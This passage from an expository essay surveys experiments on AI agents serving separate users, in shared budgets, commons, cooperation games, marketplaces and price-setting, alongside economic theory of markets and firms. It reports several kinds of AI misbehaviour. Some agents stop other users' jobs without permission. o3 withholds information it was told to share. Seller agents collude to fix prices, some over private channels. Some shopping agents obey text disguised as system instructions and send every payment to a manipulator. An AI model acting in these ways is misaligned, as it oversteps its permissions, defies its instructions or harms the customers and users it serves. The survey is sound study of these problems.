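### One agent for each user

Experiments with language models show which of these problems arise in practice. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared two ways of serving several users at once. In one, a single agent, the coordinator, served everyone. In the other, each user had their own agent, and the agents could send one another messages. Unlike teams of agents inside one company, these agents had no common employer or goal. The researchers tested five models in 77 scenarios across four settings:

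- Shared budget: between 4 and 16 researchers want to run jobs overnight, but their common computing budget is too small for all of them.
- Software release: four programmers each want a bug fix in the next release, and there isn't time to test every fix.
- Clinic: urgent patients contact a fully booked clinic, which has to move a routine appointment to fit each of them in, and rebook the patient it moved.
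- Personal assistants: a group places a joint food order or booking, and one member has a special request.

The table gives results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The budget and release scores are the value of the completed work as a percentage of the best possible value. The clinic score is the percentage of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without anyone else losing theirs.

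| Setting | Opus 5, separate agents | Opus 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, coordinator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared budget | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Software release | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| Clinic, facts arrive in one call | 71% | 83% | 85% | 89% |
| Clinic, facts arrive over several calls | 70% | 85% | 45% | 60% |

In the personal assistant setting, coordinators honoured the special request about twice as often as separate agents did.

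With the shared budget, many agents did nothing. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% to 10%. Teams also spent much of the budget on work they never finished. Agents from OpenAI's GPT and Alibaba's Qwen families stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, whereas Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so a good group score can hide bad treatment of individual users.

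In the clinic, teams often failed patients despite having the information they needed. In 80% of the cases where Opus 5 teams failed a patient whose details had arrived over several calls, at least one agent had all the relevant facts by the end. Opus 5 agents tended to book these patients for a later day, while Sonnet 5 agents tended to offer alternatives such as a waiting list or advice on self-care. Among the personal assistants, someone had nearly always sent the special request to the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of cases that agent placed the order before it could read the message.

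Fairly simple changes helped, though each setting needed a different one:

- For the budget, the researchers added a leader with no jobs of its own. When its instructions were to rank jobs by value, Claude teams of four and eight did better than the coordinator, but the largest teams did not.
- For the release, they told the agents which fixes had priority and had a leader drop the last one. Both Claude models then reached 97%.
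- For the clinic, they told every agent to insist on a same-day appointment, act on information from any caller, and make the booking before ending the call. Success rose from 71% to 95% for Opus 5 and from 65% to 92% for Sonnet 5, compared with 84% and 74% for their coordinators.
- For the personal assistants, they blocked each order until the agent had read its messages. This rescued 73% of failed Opus 5 runs, compared with 46% for simply running them again.

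The clinic comparison probably overstates how well the teams did relative to the coordinators, since the coordinators appear to have worked without the extra instructions. Even so, a few lines of instructions would not have made so much difference if the agents had failed because of their users' conflicting interests. The leader of the budget teams also improved results even when it could only give advice, which agents determined to get the most for their own users would presumably have ignored.

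These remedies also depended on a rule for combining the users' interests, which the experimenters chose when they assigned a value to every job and added the values up. A researcher whose job ranked last might reasonably prefer her own agent to an efficient coordinator.

### Draining a shared reserve

A computing budget can start afresh the next day, but overuse of a fishery or an aquifer also reduces what is available later. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, studied this kind of resource in a simulation. Four agents each managed the electricity supply of one user and could draw on a shared reserve that held up to 60 kilowatt-hours (kWh). In each round the reserve grew by

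r × S × (1 − S/K)

where S is the energy in it, K is its capacity and r is the rate of renewal. Growth is fastest when the reserve is half full, and then equals r × K/4. With r at 0.611, for example, the reserve can replace at most 9.17 kWh per round.

The users needed a total of 11 kWh per round from the reserve unless they cut back. The researchers varied r so that the reserve could replace at most 13.75, 11, 10 or 9.17 kWh. They told each agent to maintain its own user's supply throughout the run, and warned that heavy use could reduce what everyone had later. The agents could not communicate or see what the others had taken.

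Groups of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 agents all kept the reserve healthy when it could replace 11 kWh or more. All three overdrew it when it could replace only 10 kWh. At 9.17 kWh, they nearly emptied it in 29 of 30 runs, and at least 93% of the resulting supply shortfall came in the second half of the run.

Self-interest alone does not explain this result, although it resembles the farmers' dilemma. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that purely self-interested users would have preserved the reserve if they gave each round 95% of the weight of the round before. At 90%, they would have drained it about as badly as the AI agents did. The agents therefore behaved as if they were impatient, although poor planning, a misunderstanding of how the reserve renews itself or a failure to coordinate could produce the same behavior.

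The agents failed at their task, because each user wanted a lasting supply and didn't get one. The study is therefore not a clear example of direct alignment succeeding while the group fails. More reasoning greatly reduced the problem for Gemini but did not help GPT or Grok.

### Agents that think alike

Separate agents can also fail to cooperate because they are too similar. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 50 copies of GPT-5.4-mini each chose between two roads every day. A trip takes 20 + 80*n*/*N* minutes on a road that *n* of the *N* drivers choose, so everyone's trip takes 60 minutes if the drivers split evenly.

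When a daily message named the road that had been less crowded the day before, the agents' trips averaged 64 minutes. When the message also warned that many drivers would probably see it and switch to that road, the average rose to 95 minutes, because nearly all the agents stayed on the crowded road, apparently to avoid a rush to the other one. With 47 drivers on one road and 3 on the other, a trip on the crowded road takes 95.2 minutes, and a driver who switched would take 26.4. The pattern lasted for all 100 rounds of the longest runs.

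Unlike the farmers' agents, these agents were not doing what was best for themselves. In Sourbut and colleagues' theorem, the loss would fall under the agents' own mistakes, w₀ − wₑ. But the mistake did noticeable harm only because so many agents made it. If one driver in 50 had misread the warning, hardly anyone would have noticed.

Groups of 20 people who got the same message and warning averaged 62 minutes. Some people habitually took the recommended road and others avoided it, which may be why the roads stayed balanced. In groups of 15 agents and 5 people, the people learned to take the road the agents avoided and averaged 44 minutes, compared with 80 for the agents. If the agents had been driving for clients, the clients would have done better by driving themselves.

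The size of the effect varied between models. The warning added only 3 minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5 minutes for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Letting GPT-5.4-mini reason before it answered lowered the average to between 70 and 75 minutes. But the newer GPT-6 Luna, with its default amount of reasoning, averaged about 90 minutes with or without the warning.

Agents can also crowd onto a resource when they learn that it has recovered. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, gave nine agents one last chance to submit a job to either of two servers. One server could finish six jobs and the other two, so the group could complete eight. All the agents saw a record showing that the larger server had just recovered from a failure. With four of the five models tested, the agents sent nearly every job to the larger server,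 so the group completed about six jobs and left the smaller server almost unused. If each agent had independently chosen the larger server with a probability of about 74%, the group would have completed 7.4 jobs on average.

Each agent then saw a number with no explanation of its purpose. When every agent in a group had a different number, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol completed 7.25 jobs on average instead of 6, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite completed 7.25 instead of about 5. Giving the whole group the same number helped Gemini much less and made Sol worse. The different numbers seem to have given identical agents a reason to act differently. They had little or no effect on GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, which kept choosing the larger server.

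*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) found that using a mixture of different models can make collective outcomes worse. Seven agents repeatedly decided whether to try to use a resource with room for only some of them. Using different models and letting the agents adapt reduced overloads when there was room for more than about half of the group, but increased them when there was less. However, the simplest agents, which did best under scarcity, had a built-in advantage because they tried to use the resource with exactly the probability that matched its capacity. The language models were also tiny by current standards. The study is a reason not to assume that variety always helps, but it is only weak evidence about the assistants people actually use.

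### Incompetence, conflict and more capable agents

Some failures to cooperate may not come from incompetence, so better AI may not remove them. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested ten agents that had no conflict of interest and needed information from one another to finish their tasks. The agents lost nothing by sharing it, and their instructions were to maximise the group's revenue. OpenAI's o3 completed 17% as many tasks as perfect play would have, while the weaker o3-mini completed 50%. Across eight models, all now superseded, general capability did not predict success.

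To find out why, the researchers automated half of the exchange at a time. When the system answered every request for information automatically, o3 reached 95% of perfect play, but it reached only 15% when the system made the requests and the agents had to answer them. It could do the work but often withheld or delayed information that others needed. Models like o3 did better with a small bonus for sharing, while models that struggled with the task itself did better with explicit instructions.

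Agents whose interests coincide can therefore fail to cooperate for reasons other than incompetence. But o3's behaviour was also a failure of direct alignment, because it had clear instructions to help the group. An agent that reliably followed its instructions would have shared the information.

In a prisoner's dilemma, however, a loyal and competent agent defects, as the farmers' agents did by pumping hard. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four games, including a prisoner's dilemma and a traveller's dilemma, and told them to maximise their own points. In single rounds, the more recent models nearly always defected. Only the older GPT-4o often cooperated, and it had the worst results for itself. The researchers then added arrangements meant to make cooperation worthwhile. The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the agents achieved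 on average.

| Arrangement | Share of the possible gain |
| --- | --- |
| None | 7% |
| New partners each round, with records of their past behaviour | 23% to 32% |
| Repeated rounds with the same partners | 59% |
| A mediator that agents can let choose for them | 70% |
| Contracts with payments that depend on what each agent does | 80% |

In theory, nearly all of these arrangements can sustain full cooperation among selfish players, so the differences probably reflect how well current models use them. Tewolde and colleagues also simulated users switching to whichever models earned the most. Switching raised cooperation close to its maximum when agents had contracts, mediators or repeated rounds. Without any arrangement, it drove out the more generous agents and reduced the gain to about 2%.

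Other experiments found more generosity. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini agents cooperated at least 96% of the time in a game where players contribute to a common fund, while Grok did so 16% of the time and Qwen never did. Yet Qwen cooperated in every round of the repeated prisoner's dilemma in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), where most models were more cooperative than people. The results evidently depend heavily on the model version, the game and the instructions. A generous agent may also be less loyal than its user wants, so users who care only about their own results have a reason to replace it.

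More capable agents should make fewer mistakes like those on the two roads, although newer models are not always better, as GPT-6 Luna shows. They may also get better at agreeing on how to cooperate, as Kosoy suggested when proposing to leave that problem to the first aligned systems. CoopEval gives this idea some support, because the agents wrote the contracts and designed the mediators themselves, then voted on which to use. But the experimenters guaranteed that every payment was made and every mediator acted as promised. A court or a water authority could enforce an agreement between the two farmers, but two rival governments would have no such enforcer, however well their agents drafted the treaty.

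## Markets in which AI agents bargain for people

The two farmers' agents pump too much water from the reservoir because it is free. If a company owned the reservoir and charged for each litre, each agent would buy only the water that earned its farmer more than the price, and neither would have to trust the other. Markets are therefore the most promising setting for AI that is loyal only to its own user, since with the right prices such agents can still produce a good result for the group.

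### What the welfare theorems guarantee

The first welfare theorem, which Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu independently proved in its modern form in 1951, gives conditions under which a market reaches a Pareto-efficient outcome:

- Everything people care about has a price, so there are no externalities.
- Nobody is big enough to influence prices.
- Buyers and sellers know the prices and the quality of the goods.
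- Everyone would always like a little more of something.

The proof is short for a market that only exchanges existing goods. Suppose another way of sharing out the same goods made Rosa better off and nobody worse off. Rosa's new goods must cost more than she could afford, or she would have bought them already. Everyone else's new goods must cost at least as much as the ones they chose, or they could have bought the new goods and had money left over for something more. The new sets of goods would therefore cost more in total than the old ones, which is impossible because both contain the same goods at the same prices.

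The theorem assumes that everyone buys what is best for themselves, which is what a loyal agent would do for its user. An agent that compares every price and reads every contract could also bring real markets closer to the theorem's assumptions about information. But the theorem does not determine how much each person gets, because what people can spend depends on what they have to sell. Suppose a translator works 40 hours a week at $20 an hour and earns $800. If AI lowers the market price of translation to $1 an hour, she earns $40 for the same work. The market may be as efficient as before, and her agent may find excellent bargains, but it has only $40 a week to spend.

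In principle, redistribution could remedy this. Under the second welfare theorem, which requires some further assumptions, a society can reach any efficient outcome by first redistributing what people own and then letting them trade. A government could tax the owners of AI and pay the translator, but nothing in the market would force it to do so.

### Coase and the cost of bargaining

The first welfare theorem fails when there is an externality, because the harm has no price. Coase argued that if bargaining cost nothing, the people involved would reach an efficient outcome whichever side the law favoured.

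In the factory example, the neighbours paid the owner to cancel a night shift that earned $100 and cost them $150. If the neighbours had a legal right to quiet, the owner would have to pay them at least $150 to run the shift, which is more than it earns, so the owner would cancel it. The shift stops in both cases, but the legal right is worth at least $100 to whoever holds it.

Now suppose 150 neighbours lose $1 each. Stopping the shift creates a total gain of $50, so the deal is worth making only if finding the neighbours, agreeing on terms and collecting the money costs less than about 33 cents per neighbour. Just reading the first letter would take each neighbour time worth more than that.

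Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, argue that AI agents could do this work at very low cost, because it consists largely of learning prices, negotiating, writing contracts and checking that people keep to them. At one cent per household, bargaining over the night shift would cost $1.50 and the deal would go ahead. In a programme thesis for ARIA, a British public research funder, Obadia (2026) describes AI as collapsing these costs and imagines agents that represent people faithfully in negotiations.

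Krier's essay *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* applies the argument to whole cities. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. In one example, a child has asthma, so the family's agent asks for a "clean air fee" from diesel trucks that enter the street. A delivery truck's agent compares the fee with the cost of a detour. If a neighbour is in labour and needs the fastest route to hospital, everyone's agents drop their prices to clear the way. A ban on diesel would block essential trips as well as frivolous ones.

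Making bargaining easier can also create problems. When AI makes it easy to write a tailored job application, employers receive far more of them and find it harder to pick the right person. Shahidi and colleagues treat this as an externality between agents, because applications that are individually worth sending can together congest the market. They also note that many economists expected the internet to eliminate price differences between sellers, and it largely didn't. Sellers may respond to better shopping agents by making their prices harder to compare. Shahidi and colleagues regard the net effect on welfare as an open empirical question.

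### Deals that fail because people hide what they want

Even if negotiation were free, people would still have a reason to hide how much a deal is worth to them. In 1983, Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite (the Satterthwaite of the theorem on strategic voting) proved that this is enough to make some good deals fail. They considered a seller with one object and a single buyer. Each knows their own value for the object but not the other's, and neither can be sure in advance that a worthwhile trade exists. No method of bargaining can then meet all four of these conditions:

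- The object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does.
- Both sides act in their own interest.
- Neither side expects to lose by taking part.
- Nobody else has to put in money.

A subsidy would remove the incentive to lie. Suppose the buyer pays whatever value the seller states, and the seller receives whatever value the buyer states. Neither can improve their own price by lying, so both may as well tell the truth. But if the seller's value is $40 and the buyer's is $60, the buyer pays $40, the seller receives $60, and an outsider has to supply the missing $20, which is the entire gain from the trade.

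Myerson and Satterthwaite also worked out the best possible method when both values are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. It trades only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. If *g* is the gap between the two values, a positive gap of size *g* has a probability density of 1 − *g*. The average gain if every worthwhile trade took place would be

∫₀¹ g(1 − g) dg = 1/6

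and starting the integral at 1/4 instead of 0 gives 9/64. The best method therefore captures about 84% of the possible gain. It misses 44% of the worthwhile trades, but these are the least valuable ones.

A simple procedure reaches this limit. The buyer and seller each write down a price in secret, and if the buyer's is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson found an equilibrium in which a buyer with value *v* offers 2*v*/3 + 1/12 and a seller with value *c* asks for 2*c*/3 + 1/4. On a scale from $0 to $100, a seller whose value is $40 asks for $51.67 and a buyer whose value is $60 offers $48.33, so they don't trade, even though a trade would have produced a total gain of $20. Cleverer agents would not change this, because each side's strategy is already the best reply to the other's.

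AI could get around the limit by changing what the two sides know, because the theorem would no longer apply if an agent could prove its user's true value or a seller's AI could predict it. But a seller who knows that the buyer would pay $60 can charge $59. The trade would go ahead, but the buyer would gain almost nothing. Buyers' agents would therefore have a reason to keep secrets, as Shahidi and colleagues expect them to.

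Competition also helps, because hardly anyone can move the price by bluffing in a market with many buyers and sellers of the same thing. The loss shrinks quickly as the market grows. The problem is worst for things that a whole neighbourhood shares. George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1990 that when many people each have a veto and their values are private, the chance that a worthwhile project goes ahead can shrink towards zero as the group grows.

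Krier proposes a "bargaining club" for such cases. Each homeowner privately states the least they would accept to let a developer build. Software turns these figures into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, and if the developer accepts, everyone gets the same price. Krier argues that homeowners do best by answering honestly, because exaggerating can make the deal fail but can't raise a homeowner's own payment.

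The homeowner with the highest minimum can gain by exaggerating it. Suppose three homeowners would accept $10,000, $20,000 and $30,000. If all three have to agree on a common price, it must be $30,000 each, or $90,000 in total. If the developer would pay up to $100,000, the third homeowner could claim to need $33,000 and get it. If the developer would pay only $70,000, the deal fails even when everyone is honest, although the three need only $60,000 between them. Krier also suggests a regular tax on whatever price people claim, which would make bluffing expensive, but it would be just as expensive for someone who truly could not bear to leave.

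Bargaining by AI agents could still help despite these problems. Most externalities today lead to no bargaining at all, so capturing even half of the possible gains would be a large improvement. But for agents to replace much of what governments do, as Krier hopes, they would have to bargain successfully in large groups with conflicting interests, where theory gives the least reason to expect success.

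### Competition between misaligned AI providers

The agents discussed so far are loyal to their users. Many people will use an agent that belongs to the shop or platform they are dealing with. Shahidi and colleagues compare such agents to the shoes a bowling alley lends out. An agent of this kind is convenient and has detailed information about the platform, but it may steer its user towards whatever its owner wants to sell.

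*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) proves that competition can protect users even if every available AI has an agenda. Its example is a doctor who consults AI systems built by drug companies. Each company wants patients to get well, but also wants the doctor to prescribe its own drug. The numbers below illustrate the example for a patient who would do better on drug A.

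| | Value to the patient | Value to company A | Value to company B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doctor prescribes drug A | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Doctor prescribes drug B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Company B wants the doctor to prescribe the worse drug. But the average of the two companies' values equals the patient's values, 0.8 for drug A and 0.5 for drug B, because one company's gain from a biased prescription is the other's loss.

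The general condition is that some weighted mix of the providers' utilities comes close to the user's. For every action *a* the user might take and every state of the world *y*,

|Σ wᵢUᵢ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

where *u* is the user's utility, Uᵢ is a provider's utility, the weights wᵢ are not negative and add up to 1, *c* is a constant, and ε is the largest error. In one version of the model, the providers each commit to how their AI will behave, and the user then tries them out and picks the best. Collina and colleagues prove that in any equilibrium the user does at least as well as with a perfectly aligned AI, minus 2ε.

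The proof depends on what a provider could do to win the user:

1. Suppose the user does worse than the theorem promises. Any provider could then attract the user by making its AI behave as a perfectly aligned one would.
2. In equilibrium, no provider gains from such a switch. The weighted mix of their utilities therefore can't rise either.
3. The mix is always within ε of the user's utility, apart from the constant. If the mix doesn't rise, the user can gain at most 2ε from the switch, so the user was not doing worse than promised after all.

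In the doctor's case, if both AIs recommended drug B to this patient, company A could raise its own value from 0.3 to 1.0 by giving honest advice.

The protection is weaker when providers share a bias. Suppose both companies also gain 0.2 whenever the doctor prescribes any drug instead of exercise. Even with the best choice of constant, an equal mix of their utilities now has an error of at least 0.1, and the guarantee allows the doctor's patients to lose 0.2. Chatbot companies share this kind of bias if they all earn more when people spend longer talking to their products.

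Collina and colleagues tested whether a mix of AIs can match a person's judgments better than any one of the AIs does. In one test, a language model with a fixed prompt played the person and judged 1,000 moral scenarios. The same model, given 100 rewordings of that prompt, played the AIs. The best weighted mix matched the simulated person substantially better than the best single AI did. They found the same with average film ratings and with real people's answers to opinion surveys. But rewording a prompt probably produces errors in many directions, which tend to cancel out, so the test is weaker evidence about AIs whose errors all make money for the companies that provide them.

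The guarantee also covers only the user, so competition can achieve direct alignment without social alignment. For example, if a doctor wants each patient to recover quickly and doesn't care about antibiotic resistance, competing AIs will help the doctor overprescribe antibiotics.

### Agents that go shopping

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents in a simulated market built at Microsoft. In its larger version, agents for 100 customers looked for restaurants or building contractors among 300 businesses, each of which also had an agent. A customer's agent searched a directory, messaged businesses about prices and features such as parking, received offers and paid for one. A purchase that met every requirement was worth twice the average price of the items to the customer, and any other purchase was worth nothing. If an order cost $20 on average, an agent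 that met every requirement for $18 gained its customer $22, while one that paid $18 at a restaurant without the required parking lost its customer $18.

When the directory supplied the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly achieved the highest possible total benefit for customers. When agents had to write their own searches, the leading companies' models learned useful information by asking questions, and still did better than a rule that chose the cheapest business with the right items and ignored the other requirements.

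As the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, the customers' total gain fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they saw. Depending on the model, agents also chose the first of three offers 60% to 100% of the time and rarely or never chose the third. Bansal and colleagues estimated that answering first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. In such a market, a restaurant would gain more from replying a second sooner than from cutting its prices, so competition would do little to keep prices down.

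Some businesses also tried to manipulate the agents with invented awards, scare stories about competitors, or text disguised as system instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these attempts. Disguised instructions often led GPT-4o and two small open models to send every payment to the manipulator.

All these models are now out of date, and newer ones may well wait for a second offer. Unlike real agents, the ones tested also had no chance to learn from earlier purchases. The results are better evidence that a marketplace's rules matter than that AI agents are bad shoppers. For instance, a marketplace could remove the reward for speed by holding all offers for a minute before showing them to the customer's agent.

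### Stronger and weaker negotiators

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded employees' real belongings. Claude interviewed 69 employees, for less than ten minutes each, about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each employee's agent then had $100 to spend and negotiated with the others for a week without consulting anyone. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. One agent bought its user a snowboard identical to the one he already had. Participants rated the deals as fair on average, and 46% said they would pay for such a service.

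The company ran four versions of the market at once and honoured the deals from only one. In two of them, it randomly gave each person an agent running either Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model, or the smaller Haiku 4.5. People with Opus completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. An Opus agent sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, and in another version of the market a Haiku agent sold it to the same buyer for $38.

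People with the weaker agent, Haiku, didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. On a scale where 4 is perfectly fair, they rated their deals 4.06, and people with Opus rated theirs 4.05. Of the 28 people who had each model once, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 those with Haiku, a split that could easily be due to chance. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no detectable effect on sales or prices, so tougher instructions didn't seem to make up for a weaker model.

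The employees could not tell which AI was better even when they saw the results side by side, which is a problem for the hope that competition will weed out bad agents. Krier expects users to abandon agents that serve them poorly, and the proof by Collina and colleagues assumes that the user can tell which AI is best. But the employees were volunteers trading with colleagues for small sums, and someone selling a house would have more reason to compare agents. Independent tests of how well agents negotiate would also help users compare them.

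In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) simulated larger purchases, with nine language models bargaining over real electronic goods, vehicles and homes. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost, and only the buyer's agent knew the buyer's budget. To measure the effect of unequal agents, the researchers compared pairings of models on 39 negotiations that ended in a deal under every pairing examined. The table shows some of the results, with DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model.

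| Buyer's model | Seller's model | Average discount | Change in average price paid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | (baseline) |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | +2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | +1.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | −14.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.3% | −6.9% |

Sellers lost much more from having a weak agent than buyers did. The percentages in the last column depend mostly on the most expensive items, since 2% of the price of a house is more money than any saving on a phone.

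Some agents also failed their users outright. GPT-3.5 exceeded its buyer's budget about 6% of the time, and the smallest Qwen model tested did so about 12% of the time. Several weaker models told the seller their budget and then paid more than the retail price. Buyers with large budgets generally got smaller discounts, because their agents tended to settle once a price was within budget. Better models have probably fixed much of this, but the gap between the best agents and the ones most people can afford may last.

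The size of those gaps depends on what makes an agent good. Software is cheap to copy, so everyone might end up with much the same negotiator, just as billionaires use much the same phones as everyone else. But Shahidi and colleagues note that if agents bargain better with more computing power, their price could rise with the stakes. A landlord with 10,000 flats could then spend far more on negotiating the standard lease than any one tenant could. The researcher Jan Kulveit also argues that such inequality is a reason not to rely on AI representatives.

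Gaps in quality between people's agents need not make a market less efficient, because a better negotiator mostly moves money from one side to the other. But they matter for the weaker conclusion that AI would leave representation no worse than before. Someone who haggles badly today may be better off with a mediocre agent than with none, yet still fall further behind people with excellent agents.

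### Sellers' agents that fix prices

In the experiments on shared budgets and reserves, users suffered because their agents failed to cooperate, but customers in a market can also suffer when sellers' agents cooperate with each other.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which three to eight agents sold the same product. Each agent paid a wholesale price of 10 and had instructions to maximise its own profit. In this kind of market, known as Bertrand competition, customers buy from the cheapest seller. If five sellers all charge 15 and share 100 customers equally, each makes a profit of 20 × 5 = 100. A seller that cut its price to 14.90 would get all the customers and make 490. The others would have to follow, and the price would fall close to 10.

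When the agents had a private channel, they started to collude almost at once. In the first round, one pointed out that a price war would only destroy everyone's profits, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When the researchers removed all direct communication, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny by watching the public listings.

Anthropic also counts silent price matching as collusion. Matching prices are weaker evidence of collusion than an explicit agreement, because competition also pushes sellers of identical goods towards one price. A price that stays well above cost is stronger evidence. Silent coordination is also harder to punish, since competition law in the United States and the European Union mostly targets agreements between sellers.

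These agents did what the sellers wanted, and did it competently. Better direct alignment would not stop them from colluding unless the sellers wanted to compete or the law required it. Customers' agents could counter this by searching more widely or buying as a group, but that won't help much if every seller's agent is monitoring the same listings. A regulator could at least forbid private channels between competitors' agents and check their messages, which is easier than listening in on human managers.

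### People missing from the bargain

Bargaining counts people's interests in proportion to what they can pay. Suppose a truck can take either of two streets, and its fumes would do equal harm on both. Residents of the rich street would pay $50 to keep it away, while residents of the poor street can afford only $5. If drivers may use any street, the rich residents pay and the truck takes the poor street. If residents have a right to clean air, the driver must pay the residents of whichever street the truck uses. This is much better for the poor residents, but the driver will probably still choose their street, because people who need the money will accept less.

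Krier acknowledges that poverty distorts bargains in this way, and thinks democratic politics should decide who starts with which rights. The essay also proposes several ways to help people with little money. Governments could give out vouchers for AI agents, much as they provide public defenders. Ten thousand residents' agents could form a coalition within moments and name a joint price for a factory's pollution. On questions such as the character of a neighbourhood, agents could cast equal votes instead of making bids.

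A voucher could buy a poor family an excellent AI agent, but the family might still have nothing to offer in a negotiation. Bargaining as a coalition helps more, especially if the members have a right they can refuse to sell. Equal votes would remove the advantage of wealth, but they bring back the difficulties of combining conflicting preferences. Someone would also have to decide which questions to settle by voting and which by paying, and the rich and the poor would probably disagree.

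Some harms are too large for anyone to pay for. If a company's product has a small chance of killing millions of people, the company's promise to compensate them would be worthless. Krier leaves such risks to the state, which would have to forbid them, and also relies on it to enforce the bargains that agents make.

Future people cannot bargain. Present owners have some reason to look after them, because a forest that will still be valuable in 50 years sells for more today. But this incentive is weaker for benefits further in the future. At an interest rate of 5% a year, preventing $1 million of damage that would occur in 200 years is worth about $58 today. The first welfare theorem does not solve the problem, because it applies only when everyone affected can trade. A government could appoint an AI agent to bargain for future residents and give it a budget. However, those residents could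 not authorise, correct or replace the agent, and people alive today would set its budget.

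## Firms and their shareholders

A company bargains in a market as if it were one person, but it may have thousands of owners who want different things, as well as directors and managers with their own aims. An AI system can't be aligned with "the company" until someone decides whose aims count.

Suppose a chemical company could stop treating its waste water and release it into a river. This would be legal. It would add $100 million to the company's profit and cost the breweries, fish farms and other firms downstream $120 million. What the company's AI system recommends depends on what it is aligned with:

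- The share price: release the water, because investors pay more for a more profitable company.
- The shareholders' welfare: it depends on what else they own and how much they mind harming others.
- The board: do whatever the directors have asked for.
- The managers: release the water if their bonuses depend on this year's profit, even if lawsuits would cost the company more later.
- The company's stated mission: treat the water if the mission is to protect the river, though most mission statements are too vague to settle such a question.

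### Share value and shareholder welfare

The economist Milton Friedman argued in 1970 that executives should run a company as its owners wish, which he said generally means making as much money as possible within the law and ethical custom. Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, accept that executives should serve the owners but argue that owners care about more than money. Some people, for example, pay extra for electric cars or free-range chicken. If someone would spend $100 of her own money to prevent $120 of pollution damage, she may well want a company she owns to do the same.

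Friedman argued that companies should make money and let shareholders decide what good to do with it. This works for charity, because a shareholder can give away a dollar as effectively as the company can, but it works badly when a harm is easier to prevent than to undo. Hart and Zingales give the example of Walmart selling high-capacity magazines of the kind used in mass shootings. Shareholders could spend their dividends on gun control, but it might be more efficient for Walmart not to sell the magazines.

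In their model, each shareholder gives harm to others a weight λ, from 0 for someone who ignores it to 1 for someone who counts it as fully as profit. A shareholder with a vote on the matter chooses the clean option if

π(clean) > π(dirty) − λd

where π is the company's profit and d is the damage from the dirty option. For the river, the difference in profit is 100 and the damage is 120, so a shareholder votes to treat the water if λ is above 100/120, or about 0.83. If people above that level hold most of the votes, an AI system that served the shareholders' welfare would keep treating the water, while one that served the share price would not.

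One advantage of the share price as a goal for AI is that anyone can look it up. Hart and Zingales themselves call shareholder welfare a slippery concept to define and measure, and suggest that directors poll shareholders on a few fundamental choices. But they accept that if shareholders' social preferences differ enough, the usual problems of collective choice might make market value the best practical goal.

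### When shareholders agree

In the model, shareholders also vote unanimously in two cases. If treating the water were more profitable, everyone would vote for it. If releasing the water did only $80 million of damage, everyone would vote to release it, because even a shareholder with a λ of 1 would count a net gain of $20 million. Shareholders disagree only when releasing the water is more profitable but the damage exceeds the extra profit.

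Older economic theory gives conditions under which all shareholders want their company to maximize its market value. Markets must be complete, meaning that people can trade every good and insure against every event, and the company must be too small to influence prices or wages. The company then affects its shareholders only through their wealth. With imperfect competition, shareholders may disagree even if they are all selfish. A General Motors shareholder who is about to buy one of its cars may want lower prices, and one who works there may want higher wages.

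Externalities can divide selfish shareholders too. The table shows what two investors would gain or lose if the chemical company released its waste water.

| Who bears the $120 million cost | Owner of 1% of this company only | Owner of 1% of every company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Other companies | Gains $1 million | Loses $0.2 million |
| People who own no shares | Gains $1 million | Gains $1 million |

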